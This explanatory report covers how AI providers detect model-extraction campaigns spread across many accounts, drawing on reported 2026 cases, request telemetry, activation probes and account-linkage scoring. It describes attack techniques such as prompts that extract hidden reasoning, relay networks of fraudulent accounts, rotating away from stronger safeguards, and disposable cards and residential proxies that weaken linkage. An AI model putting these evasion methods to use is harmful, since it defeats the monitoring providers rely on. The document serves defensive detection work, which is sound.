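# Detecting probing campaigns spread across many accounts of an AI service

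## What a distributed probing campaign is, and the cases reported in 2026

A distributed probing campaign is an attempt by one actor to study an AI model, or copy its abilities, by sending it queries from many accounts at once. Each account on its own looks like an ordinary customer's. The company running the model can recognise the campaign only by noticing that the accounts belong together, which is hard when many honest customers ask similar things at similar times.

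In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed figures on traffic they believed to be organised extraction, and three US government agencies issued an advisory on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies have between them accused eight Chinese firms by name. The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Moonshot, one of the eight, denies that it built its latest model through such extraction, and some outside specialists find the public evidence thin.

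A provider is a company that runs an AI model and offers it to customers, either on a chat website or through an API, the interface that a customer's software uses to send requests. An account is a customer's registration with the provider. A key is a credential the customer's software sends with each request so the provider knows whom to serve and bill. A thief can use a stolen key without opening an account. Probing means sending queries to learn about the model or its safeguards, or to collect its answers, rather than to use the answers for their stated purpose. A campaign is probing by one actor, spread over several accounts.

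A provider cannot directly observe two parts of that last definition. Its records show accounts and keys, but it has to infer that one actor is behind several of them. The records also show what a customer asked, but the provider has to infer why.

### What the queries are for

Some actors try many phrasings against a safeguard and keep the ones that get through. The safeguard may be the model's trained habit of refusing, a classifier (a separate program that checks requests and answers for prohibited content), or the measures that hide a model's reasoning. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers commonly show customers only a summary because the full text is good training material for a rival. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes an unnamed lab that sent over twelve thousand requests to Claude, Anthropic's model,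 each using a different technique to extract the full reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger collection effort.

Collecting answers to train a copy leaves a different trace, because the collector needs the model to answer a large number of hard questions well. These requests may never trigger a filter. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers openly do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. The technique itself is not improper, but providers object when a competitor uses it in violation of their terms of service.

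Mapping, the search for models and endpoints that respond, takes less effort. (An endpoint is the network address for reaching a particular model.) Many organisations run models on their own servers, or run proxy servers that pass requests on to a commercial model at the organisation's expense, and some leave these open to the internet by mistake. The security company GreyNoise operates honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, and made some of them look like installations of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. These decoys recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses generated 80,469 of the sessions in eleven days starting on 28 December, trying at least 73 model endpoints. The senders used the request formats of OpenAI and Google, and asked for models from every major family.

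The senders used simple messages. They wrote "hi" 32,716 times, asked 27,778 times how many states the United States has, and sent an empty message 8,073 times. GreyNoise believes they wanted to learn which model was answering without setting off an alarm. It also believes they were professionals compiling a list of targets, since both addresses had long histories of attacks on known software flaws. This reading is plausible, but the decoys were not a commercial provider's service with customer accounts to hide among, and the senders did not try to spread the work over thousands of identities. The case therefore shows what mapping queries look like, but not how well a careful actor could conceal them.

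The purposes also overlap. The lab with the twelve thousand requests probed a safeguard so that it could collect answers afterwards. Someone who finds an open proxy server by mapping gains access at someone else's expense, and large collection efforts rely partly on stolen access.

### Why one request looks harmless

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, a post of 23 February 2026, includes an approximate version of a prompt that the company had seen repeatedly. It begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Nothing in the prompt is objectionable, and a consultant working on a spreadsheet might write the same thing.

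The difficulty comes more from base rates than from how well a provider reads requests. After a provider has read a request, the odds that it belongs to a campaign equal the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how often campaigns send such text divided by how often honest customers do. If, for illustration, one request in 10,000 comes from a campaign, and campaigns send prompts of this kind five times as often as honest customers, a provider that blocked every such prompt would block about 2,000 honest requests for each campaign request. A better classifier would hardly help, because campaigns and honest customers send the same text.

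Anthropic says the prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. One customer might well want a rigorous data analyst, but hundreds of unconnected customers would be unlikely to ask for one in nearly the same words at that volume. Anthropic's listed hallmarks are a massive volume of requests concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training a model.

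Students working on the same assignment, or users of a product with a built-in prompt, will also send near-identical text from many accounts. This benign coordination can defeat any argument that the text is too similar to be a coincidence. Calling accounts "coordinated", as Anthropic's description does, also presupposes that somebody has already established a link between them. Without that link, the provider knows only that many accounts sent similar prompts.

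### The reported cases

Google reported the first of the 2026 cases on 12 February, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Over 100,000 prompts had tried to make its Gemini model write out its full reasoning in the user's language. Google thought the breadth of the questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the hidden reasoning. It did not say how many accounts were involved or who was responsible, but attributed model extraction in general to private companies and researchers around the world.

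Eleven days later Anthropic did name names. It accused three Chinese labs of drawing more than 16 million exchanges (a request together with its answer) from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The shares were very unequal:

- DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 exchanges. Some had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which let it serve as the scorer in another model's training. Others had it rewrite politically sensitive questions into versions that would pass censorship.
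- Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million, on coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision. It used hundreds of accounts of various types, and the variety made them harder to recognise as one operation.
- MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, on coding and tool use. Anthropic caught this campaign while it was still running. When the company released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

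Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and relay services have emerged to provide access. A relay forwards its users' requests to another company's model through accounts that the relay controls. Anthropic reported that one relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts simultaneously and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Because a single account may carry both a lab's distillation prompts and a student's homework questions, even correctly classifying the account does not establish the purpose of any one request.

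The US government took up the subject in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of systematic extraction from American models since late 2024, and listed which models each had targeted. They wrote only one thing about the Chinese state's role, that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies put the overall scale at billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) over millions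 of requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, which is less precise than the companies' own figures.

The largest numbers come from Anthropic's September report, which covers seven Chinese labs. Operators affiliated with Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models, account for over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, roughly nine times the February total for all three labs. Each request carried a fixed instruction that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of these relay accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so they did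 not belong to a single campaign.

Account totals of this kind depend heavily on what the company chose to count. In late June, Anthropic put the number of Alibaba's accounts at 25,000, according to vc.ru's *Китай «отмахнулся» от обвинений в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-моделей*. The June and September figures are not interchangeable and may cover different periods or different pools of accounts.

Moonshot, by contrast, silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them, according to Anthropic. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers were doing real work and thought they were using Kimi, so their messages were ordinary use apart from the route they took. One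 customer was an engineer whose queries contained live credentials from several large Chinese companies. The relayed requests were only a small part of the more than 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot between May and July.

The remaining cases in the September report vary in size and method. Anthropic attributes 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek, and says DeepSeek also relayed some of its own customers' requests. Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, rotated through 273 accounts over ten days and ran 770,609 exchanges through a process for cleaning up captured reasoning. It also tried to collect cyber-security skills from Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model. When the safeguards degraded the results, Zhipu switched to older or rival models whose safeguards its staff judged weaker. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through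 Claude, sending more than 400,000 requests from more than 1,500 accounts in 20 days.

Two other firms barely appear as account holders. Anthropic found that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. No pattern in SenseTime's own accounts could have revealed the purchases, because the requests came from users with no connection to the lab. MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company, apparently to collect the requests that the relay's users sent and the responses they received.

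OpenAI made the last disclosure on 30 September, accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that activity began at a low level on 1 July and spiked on 24 and 25 July, when over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed the same pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. OpenAI had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July but did not say how many attempts succeeded. Further investigation found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, but OpenAI tied only a core group to Moonshot and was unsure whether all the operators were one actor.

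### Requests per account

The last column shows the reported number of requests divided by the reported numbers of accounts and days, which gives a rough idea of what each campaign looked like from a single account.

| Case | Period | Requests | Accounts | Per account per day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | one day | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | about 850 | Anthropic |
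| Zhipu, reasoning clean-up | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 | Anthropic |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | about 13 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot relay | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 | Anthropic |
| Reasoning extraction at OpenAI | 2 days | 16,000 | more than 4,000 | about 2 | Tom's Hardware |

These are averages, and some rest on assumptions. For Alibaba, dividing the full 151 million exchanges by 3,500 accounts and the roughly 90 days from May to July gives another estimate, about 480 a day per account. Anthropic's count of 3,500 accounts is for the peak, so the true average would be lower if more accounts were used over the three months. The Zhipu figure assumes that all the clean-up traffic passed through the 273 accounts. If those accounts also carried the rest of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu over the same ten days,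 each sent an average of about 1,100 a day. The OpenAI row counts only requests that matched the extraction pattern, so those users may have sent many others.

Even allowing generously for error, Alibaba's accounts were roughly 80 to 150 times busier than those in the Moonshot relay, so no single limit on volume works for both. A limit of 400 requests a day would flag the average Alibaba account on either calculation but miss the relay entirely. A limit of five would catch the relay, but it would also flag ordinary users who ask a chatbot six questions in a day. Even the higher limit could flag legitimate businesses whose software automatically sends hundreds of requests a day.

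Volume limits still make a large campaign expensive. At the relay's rate of about six requests per account per day, Alibaba's peak traffic would have required around half a million accounts, and somebody would have had to register, verify and pay for each of them. These limits don't detect small or slow campaigns. To find those, the provider has to look at how accounts resemble each other.

### Who was behind the accounts

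The attributions above are claims by the companies and agencies. Anthropic tied its February accounts to particular labs through network addresses, request metadata and similar records, and described its confidence as high, but it has not released the records, so outsiders cannot repeat the inference. OpenAI and Anthropic have each accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot, which lends the claims some support, but less than two independent findings would, because Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other labs and in some cases relied on what industry partners had seen.

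One piece of evidence comes from outside the companies. According to Tom's Hardware, independent researchers tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and showed that hidden reasoning could leak when they passed it to a weaker model, and OpenAI confirmed the weakness. After the providers acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer launch the same attacks. Their work establishes that the technique was real but does not show who used it.

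The accused side has replied in most detail in Moonshot's case. On 22 July Kratsios claimed that the firm had covertly distilled American models, including Fable, to make its Kimi K3. Shen reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 appeared on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days belonged in the record books. The company also denied that K3 was made by distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that month that it was "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had copied from OpenAI too.

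The timing argument is a good answer to the claim about Fable, and later reports also make that claim look weak. Anthropic described the campaigns in its September report as aimed at its Opus models, and it reported that Zhipu was the firm trying to distil Fable. But the timing argument does not answer the older accusation, because Anthropic had already reported 3.4 million exchanges with Moonshot in February, five months before K3. In OpenAI's case, the spikes of 24 and 25 July came more than a week after K3's release, so only the low-volume activity of early July could have contributed to the model as released.

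On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the American accusations had no evidence or legal backing and were a double standard, since many US companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). According to a note accompanying the English translation, the ministry denied the practice and called it widespread in both countries in the same statement. The ministry later said that the charges in the September advisory had no factual or legal basis, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called them a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six firms in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

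Outside critics have mostly disputed the word "theft". Several specialists quoted by Shen called the American claims political or reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's September 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Anthropic also has a policy interest. Liu notes in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (2026) that the company presented the February findings as an argument for US export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported.

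These are fair reasons to read the companies' language with care, but they concern law and motive. Detection involves a narrower question, whether one party controlled a given set of accounts. The most specific published doubt on that point comes from OpenAI itself, which found thousands of users with similar prompts and felt able to attribute a core group, but had no firm view on the rest. A technique that works tends to spread, so an unknown number of those users may have picked it up independently and had no connection with Moonshot or each other.

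## What a provider can record about each request

A provider links accounts using its telemetry, the records it keeps while serving them. These records can show who sent a request, when and from where, what it contained, and what the result was. The provider has to choose which fields to record in advance. For example, if its servers don't record when each answer ends, it can't recover those times later.

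### From arrival to last byte

The server uses the key sent with each request to look up the account that owns the key, the organisation that pays for the account, and whatever the provider learned at registration, such as a payment method and whether the customer confirmed a phone number or showed an identity document. The connection shows the sender's network address, and the request usually includes the name of the software that sent it. The server also notes the time and checks the account's quota, and returns a rate-limit error if the quota is used up.

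Otherwise the request goes to the model the customer asked for, along with any tools the model may use, such as web search. Classifiers may score the prompt. Most services then stream the answer, sending each piece as the model produces it, so the server can record when it sent the first byte, when the model finished and when it sent the last byte. By then it also has the answer's text, the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer, and whether the model or a safeguard refused.

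An invented record for one request might look like this:

```
request_id            r-7f3a91
organisation          org-2210
account / key         acct-58813 / key-04c7
end_user_id           u-9b1e (supplied by the customer)
payment_method        pay-91be (a reference, not the card number)
verification          email and phone
network_address       203.0.113.24
client_software       Python library, version 2.3
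model / tools         large model / none
arrived               09:31:07.412
first_byte            09:31:08.106
generation_finished   09:31:25.390
last_byte             09:31:25.390
tokens in / out       300 / 1,700
text                  in a separate store, item t-7f3a91
embedding             384 numbers
classifier_scores     cyber attack 0.04; reasoning extraction 0.31
classifier_version    2026-09-02
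result                completed, no refusal
```

A provider can record an embedding of each request's text, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Storing the text separately from the other records lets an analyst study timing or payments without opening anyone's conversation.

Comparing this record with others is useful only as far as the provider can trust each field. The sender supplies some of the values, such as the name of the client program, and can falsify them. The provider measures the others, such as the arrival time, which the sender can affect only by choosing when to send. The ratings below are rough judgements based on this difference.

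| Field | What it can reveal about coordination | How easily a sender can falsify it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, organisation, key | Keys on one bill already belong together | Separate registrations or stolen keys hide the tie | Moderate |
| Payment and verification | One card or document behind many accounts | Harder than most, since new identities cost money or effort | High |
| Network address | Many accounts at one address or hosting company | Easily, through a relay; honest users also share addresses | High |
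| Client software | The same unusual configuration on many accounts | Easily, because the sender writes it | Low |
| Arrival, first-byte and completion times | Accounts that act together or take turns | The clock is the provider's, but the sender controls its own delays | Low to moderate |
| Token counts, model, tools | Requests of the same shape, or a simultaneous switch to a new model | Possible, but may make the answers less useful | Low to moderate |
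| Prompt and output text | Shared templates and subjects | Wording is easy to change, the subject less so | Very high |
| Embedding | Similar meaning in different words | Harder than changing the wording | High, because it still carries the meaning |
| Classifier scores | Several accounts testing the same safeguard | The provider computes them, but rewording can lower them | Moderate, because a score can cast suspicion on a customer |
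| Refusals and rate-limit errors | Work that moves to another account after a refusal | The provider generates them | Low to moderate |

Anthropic used several of these fields together in its February case against DeepSeek. The accounts shared payment methods and showed identical patterns and coordinated timing, which the company interpreted as "load balancing", or spreading one workload over many accounts. It also found that operators most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and startups, so how a customer registered is worth recording in a separate field.

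*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, uses only four fields for each request: the key, when the request arrived, when the model finished and when the last byte left. From these a provider can calculate how many requests each key had in progress at any moment, and use that to judge whether a group of keys behaves as if the same software were driving it. The last two times differ only if the provider deliberately delays the end of an answer, which Khilar proposes as a test for linked accounts.

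A company that spreads its work over ten of its own keys looks exactly like a campaign in those four fields. Adding the organisation field prevents this confusion and takes almost no extra work, since the provider already knows which keys share a bill. The field does not help with legitimate sharing between separately billed accounts, which happens at resellers.

Rejected requests belong in the log too. Khilar describes client software that uses one key until the provider answers "too many requests" and then switches to the next. In a log of only completed requests, this looks like two customers who happened to be active one after the other. If the log includes the rejection, the provider can see that the second key started just after the first hit its limit.

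Even routine metadata needs some protection. Khilar cites research in which eavesdroppers used the timing and length of tokens to infer the topics of encrypted conversations with a language model. A provider that deletes the text but keeps exact timings therefore still keeps some trace of the content.

### Cheap scores from inside the model

Classifier scores are useful only if the provider can afford to compute them for every request. Having a second language model read everything can double the cost of the service if that model is about as capable as the first. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Google has deployed to detect requests for help with cyber attacks.

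As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. These contain much of the information the model has extracted from the text. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. (The name is unrelated to probing by customers.) Because the model already computes the activations, the only extra step is running the probe. The team estimated that this takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power needed for a check by a language model.

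To build one, the researchers ran labelled prompts through the model, some of them requests for attacks and some harmless. They saved the activations from a layer in the middle of the model and trained the probe to separate the two groups. The simplest design multiplies the activations *x* of each token by a set of learned weights *w* and takes the average over all *n* tokens:

score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

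The provider acts when the score passes a threshold. Averaging the score over the whole prompt works acceptably on short prompts but fails on long ones, because one harmful sentence in a large body of code barely changes the average. The design the team selected for further tests takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt doesn't lower the score.

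The results below compare these two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small language model that the team instructed to classify the same prompts. The last column combines all the error rates and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Classifier | False alarms on harmless short coding prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks built up over several turns | Missed attacks disguised by a model | Weighted error |
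|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

Kramár and colleagues claim at one point that the selected probe outperforms language models, but in these results Flash has the lower weighted error. The results better support combining the two in a cascade, where the probe clears requests with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the uncertain ones to Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its running cost. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

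If the selected probe flagged 0.7% of a billion harmless requests a day, that would be 7 million false flags a day. A provider could not ban accounts because of these flags, but it can store each request's score and later look for groups of accounts whose scores are unusual when taken together. It should also store the classifier's version, because a probe works on one model's activations and its scores may not be comparable after the model changes.

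The main limitation of these probes for detecting campaigns is that they are built to detect cyber attacks in the prompt, so there is no reason to expect a distillation prompt asking for careful data analysis to score highly. Anthropic says it has built classifiers for attempts to draw out a model's reasoning, but it has not published how they work. The Google team also reports that its methods did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. These scores should therefore help more against people who test a safeguard clumsily and often than against those who collect ordinary answers.

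### Thousands of people behind one key

A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model typically sends all its users' requests through a few API keys, so the provider's records show a single customer. If one user probes the model through the chatbot, the records identify only the company. An actor who probes through five companies' chatbots appears in the records as five legitimate businesses.

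OpenAI and Anthropic ask such customers to label each request with an identifier for the end user. OpenAI's field is called `safety_identifier`. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* asks developers to hash the username or email address, which turns it into a string that does not show the original, and to send a session number for visitors who have not logged in. Anthropic's field is called `metadata.user_id`. Anthropic may use it to help detect abuse, and asks customers to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers.

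Honest customers have a good reason to send an identifier for each user. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can block one identifier after a clear violation without affecting the customer's other users. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access after repeated high-risk requests, usually after a warning and about seven days. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. The blocks it describes currently concern suspicious biology and chemistry requests, so they are not evidence that identifiers have helped against distillation.

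The identifiers also have unintended gaps, even when customers are honest. OpenAI's identifiers do not carry over between its interfaces, so a developer who forgets to send the same value through both makes one person look like two. Separate companies will usually give the same person different identifiers, so an actor with accounts at five companies' chatbots looks like five people.

Dishonest customers are a bigger problem, because the customer chooses the identifier. A relay hiding its users can send a new identifier with every request, or the same one with all of them. Either pattern may look odd, but the provider can't use it to identify the users.

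Services that pass requests on to several providers can preserve the label. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the company's gateway translates a customer's identifier into the field each provider uses, up to 64 characters, and sends the same value if a request moves to another provider. Two providers could in principle compare these values and find that they had served the same user. According to an unofficial copy of its documentation, OpenRouter mixes the end user's identifier into a hashed identity and never forwards the original. The hashed identity still distinguishes users as long as it stays the same across requests.

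### Models rented through a cloud company

The relay networks that Anthropic described in February also sent traffic through third-party cloud platforms. These platforms rent out several developers' models, bill their own customers and keep their own account records. How much the developer sees varies by platform, and the arrangements changed repeatedly in 2026.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models through a service called Bedrock. AWS says it runs them in its own accounts, which the models' developers cannot access. In the 3 June 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserved the right to share classifier metrics with these developers, but said it did not store prompts or outputs or pass them on.

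Later that month, as an exception, customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5 had to agree to let Bedrock send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS has since dropped that arrangement. By November, AWS's *Data retention* described the sharing option as a legacy setting and said that AWS does not currently share content with model developers. Customers of Fable 5 and its successors must instead let AWS keep the traffic and, where necessary, review it.

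What AWS keeps also differs by model. Under the current rules in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS by default stores all Fable traffic for automated analysis, but for most OpenAI models it stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. The second policy is poorly suited to detecting distillation, because a prompt that looks harmless will not be flagged, so its text will not be available to compare later. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains no content. Opus models were the main target in Anthropic's September report, so on Bedrock the text would be missing where it is most needed for this kind of detection.

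Google Cloud does the opposite for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, requiring customers to let it share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. For a version of its own Gemini 4 Argon with looser cyber-security restrictions, it also turns logged text into "anonymized shingles". In text matching, shingles are short overlapping runs of words or characters, and two texts that share many of them are probably near copies. Google Cloud does not describe its method further.

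Microsoft says that Anthropic operates the model and processes the prompts on Microsoft's Foundry platform. Claude can also be hosted on Microsoft's own cloud, Azure, but automatic safeguards can still flag content for Anthropic's staff to review, InfoQ (2026) reports. According to an unofficial copy of Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft collects billing and usage information and may share it with Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore have the text of a request while Microsoft has the best evidence of who paid for it.

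Labels attached to a request do not necessarily close these gaps. In May, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026) announced that customers could add their own metadata to more types of request, so that they could track their own use. ConductAtlas (2026), which follows changes to terms of service, reports that AWS may also notify Anthropic of metadata in requests from products such as the programming tool Claude Code, but this metadata is meant to show which product generated the use. Vercel's gateway sends end-user identifiers with requests to Claude on Bedrock, but AWS serves those requests.

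A campaign that uses a developer's own API and two cloud platforms may therefore leave three partial sets of records. Each company can look for similarities within its own set. The companies can find links between the sets only if they share content, or at least indicators such as payment references and network addresses.

### Before the answer, within minutes, over weeks

A provider can process the same fields at three speeds. Checks that run before the answer is sent have to finish while the customer waits. OpenAI, for example, may hold back a suspected user's answer while it runs additional checks, and it shows no text if the request fails them. Only checks at this stage can prevent harm. They need little storage, so they also work under zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. Anthropic still applies its real-time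 classifiers to customers with such contracts, according to its *Covered Models*.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluated each interaction individually, while some serious risks become visible only across several. It previewed a system meant to detect those risks.

Stream processing analyzes requests within seconds or minutes of their arrival. The provider keeps running totals, updated with each request, rather than searching old records. It might count requests per key in the last minute, accounts per payment method in the last hour, or accounts that have sent a given template today, and raise an alarm when a total looks abnormal. The totals are small and quick to check, but someone has to decide beforehand what to count. If a campaign changes its template, a counter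 for the old template won't include the new requests.

Batch analysis runs over hours or weeks of stored records and lets analysts ask questions that nobody thought of when the requests came in. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and immediately discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic gave this as its reason for keeping Fable traffic for 30 days. The company has a commercial interest in defending an unpopular policy, but the argument is sound for slow campaigns. If an account sends two requests a day, a week of records contains only 14 requests, which are hard to tell much from, while 30 days of records contain 60.

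In Khilar's results, how long a provider must wait depends heavily on whether it already has suspects. If another alarm had flagged a few accounts, the provider could use timing data to rank other members of some campaigns within 10 to 20 minutes. Without suspects, it would need hours of data to search 100,000 keys and about 34 hours of data for a million.

Contracts limit batch analysis more than they limit the faster checks. OpenAI leaves zero-retention customers' content out of its abuse-monitoring logs, with rare exceptions for images and files. That exclusion alone does not prevent it from recording who sent a request and when, so it may still be able to compare timing or payment when it cannot compare text.

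### How much there is to store

Suppose a provider serves a billion requests a day, each with 8 KB of text (roughly the size of the 2,000 tokens in the sample record, at about four characters per token). Storing all of this text uncompressed takes 8 TB a day.

An embedding of 384 numbers at 2 bytes each takes 768 bytes per request, or about 0.77 TB a day for all requests. The four fields in Khilar's method take 8 bytes each, or 32 bytes per request and 0.032 TB a day.

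| What the provider keeps | Per request | Per day | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 8 KB | 8 TB | 240 TB |
| Embedding | 768 bytes | 0.77 TB | 23 TB |
| Key and three times | 32 bytes | 0.032 TB | about 1 TB |

A company that can serve a billion requests a day can afford to store any of these records, even with backups and indexes. Comparing the records is harder because a billion requests form about 500 million billion pairs. If only one unrelated pair in a trillion looked alike by chance, the provider would still have about 500,000 false matches a day.

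## Linking accounts through identity, payment and network records

Linkage is the inference that one actor controls two accounts. Looking for it by comparing accounts involves far fewer pairs than comparing requests. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs, a ten-thousandth as many as a day's billion requests. The provider can skip most of these pairs by indexing its records by attribute. One entry then lists every account that pays with a given card, and the provider only needs to compare accounts in the same entry.

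Investigators usually organise these comparisons as a graph in which each account is a node. An edge joins two accounts that share an attribute, such as a card or a network address, and its weight shows how strongly that attribute suggests a single owner. A group of accounts with strong edges between them is a cluster. The provider can treat a cluster as a candidate campaign, but families and the staff of small companies will form clusters too.

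### How much a shared attribute is worth

The standard way to set the weights comes from Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), which dealt with recognising the same person in two different files. For each attribute, *m* is the chance that two accounts of one actor share it, and *u* is the chance that two unrelated accounts share it. The weight of a match is

weight = log₂(*m*/*u*)

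The result is in bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the two accounts belong together. A mismatch has a weight of log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is usually negative.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and one actor controls 20,000 of them. Those 20,000 form about 200 million pairs, or four in every million of the 50 trillion possible pairs. A random pair therefore starts with a score of log₂(0.000004), about −17.9 bits. The provider then adds the weight of each attribute the pair shares.

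| Shared attribute | *m* | *u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 0.3 | 0.000001 | +18.2 bits |
| Network block (a range of neighbouring internet addresses) | 0.5 | 0.001 | +9.0 bits |
| Client version | 0.9 | 0.1 | +3.2 bits |

If two accounts share only a card, the probability that the same actor controls both is about 55%. If they also share a network block, it rises to about 99.8%, or odds of 600 to 1. A shared network block and client version without a shared card give only about 2%. The actor's accounts match on those two attributes far more often than unrelated accounts do, but there are so many more unrelated pairs that about 5 billion of them share both attributes, compared with about 90 million pairs of the actor's accounts.

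A provider can estimate *u* by sampling random pairs of accounts. Estimating *m* is harder because the only known examples come from detected campaigns, whose accounts probably shared more attributes than those in undetected ones. The *m* of 0.3 for cards is a particularly high estimate. For three in ten pairs to share a card, a single card would have to pay for at least 6,000 of the 20,000 accounts. If each card paid for ten accounts, *m* would be about 0.00045 and the card's weight would fall to 8.8 bits. A shared card and network block would then give a probability of about 47% instead of 99.8%.

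Anthropic reported in September that the first pool of accounts in the Alibaba case used disposable email addresses, virtual cards (card numbers that an issuer generates on request) and residential proxies (which send traffic through ordinary households' internet connections). These make accounts under one actor's control less likely to share an attribute. Using a graph to analyze more than two accounts at a time can recover some of the lost evidence. Ten accounts that share a card, use one network block and registered within the same hour are harder to explain as coincidence than any two of them.

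### How innocent accounts end up in a cluster

Adding the weights is valid only if the attributes are independent, both among linked pairs and among unrelated ones. Accounts from the same office violate this assumption because colleagues may register separately, pay with the same company card and work in the same building. Two innocent accounts that share a card are therefore also likely to share a network block. If half of the unrelated pairs with a common card also had a common block, the block would add no evidence in the example above, and the probability would drop from 99.8% back to 55%.

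Virtual private networks (VPNs) cause a different error because they send many customers' traffic through the same servers. Universities and mobile operators also put many people behind a few addresses. An average *u* of 0.001 understates how often unrelated accounts share one of these addresses and overstates how often they share a small company's address. The provider can correct this by calculating *u* separately for each value, so that a match on a rare address counts for more than a match on a popular VPN.

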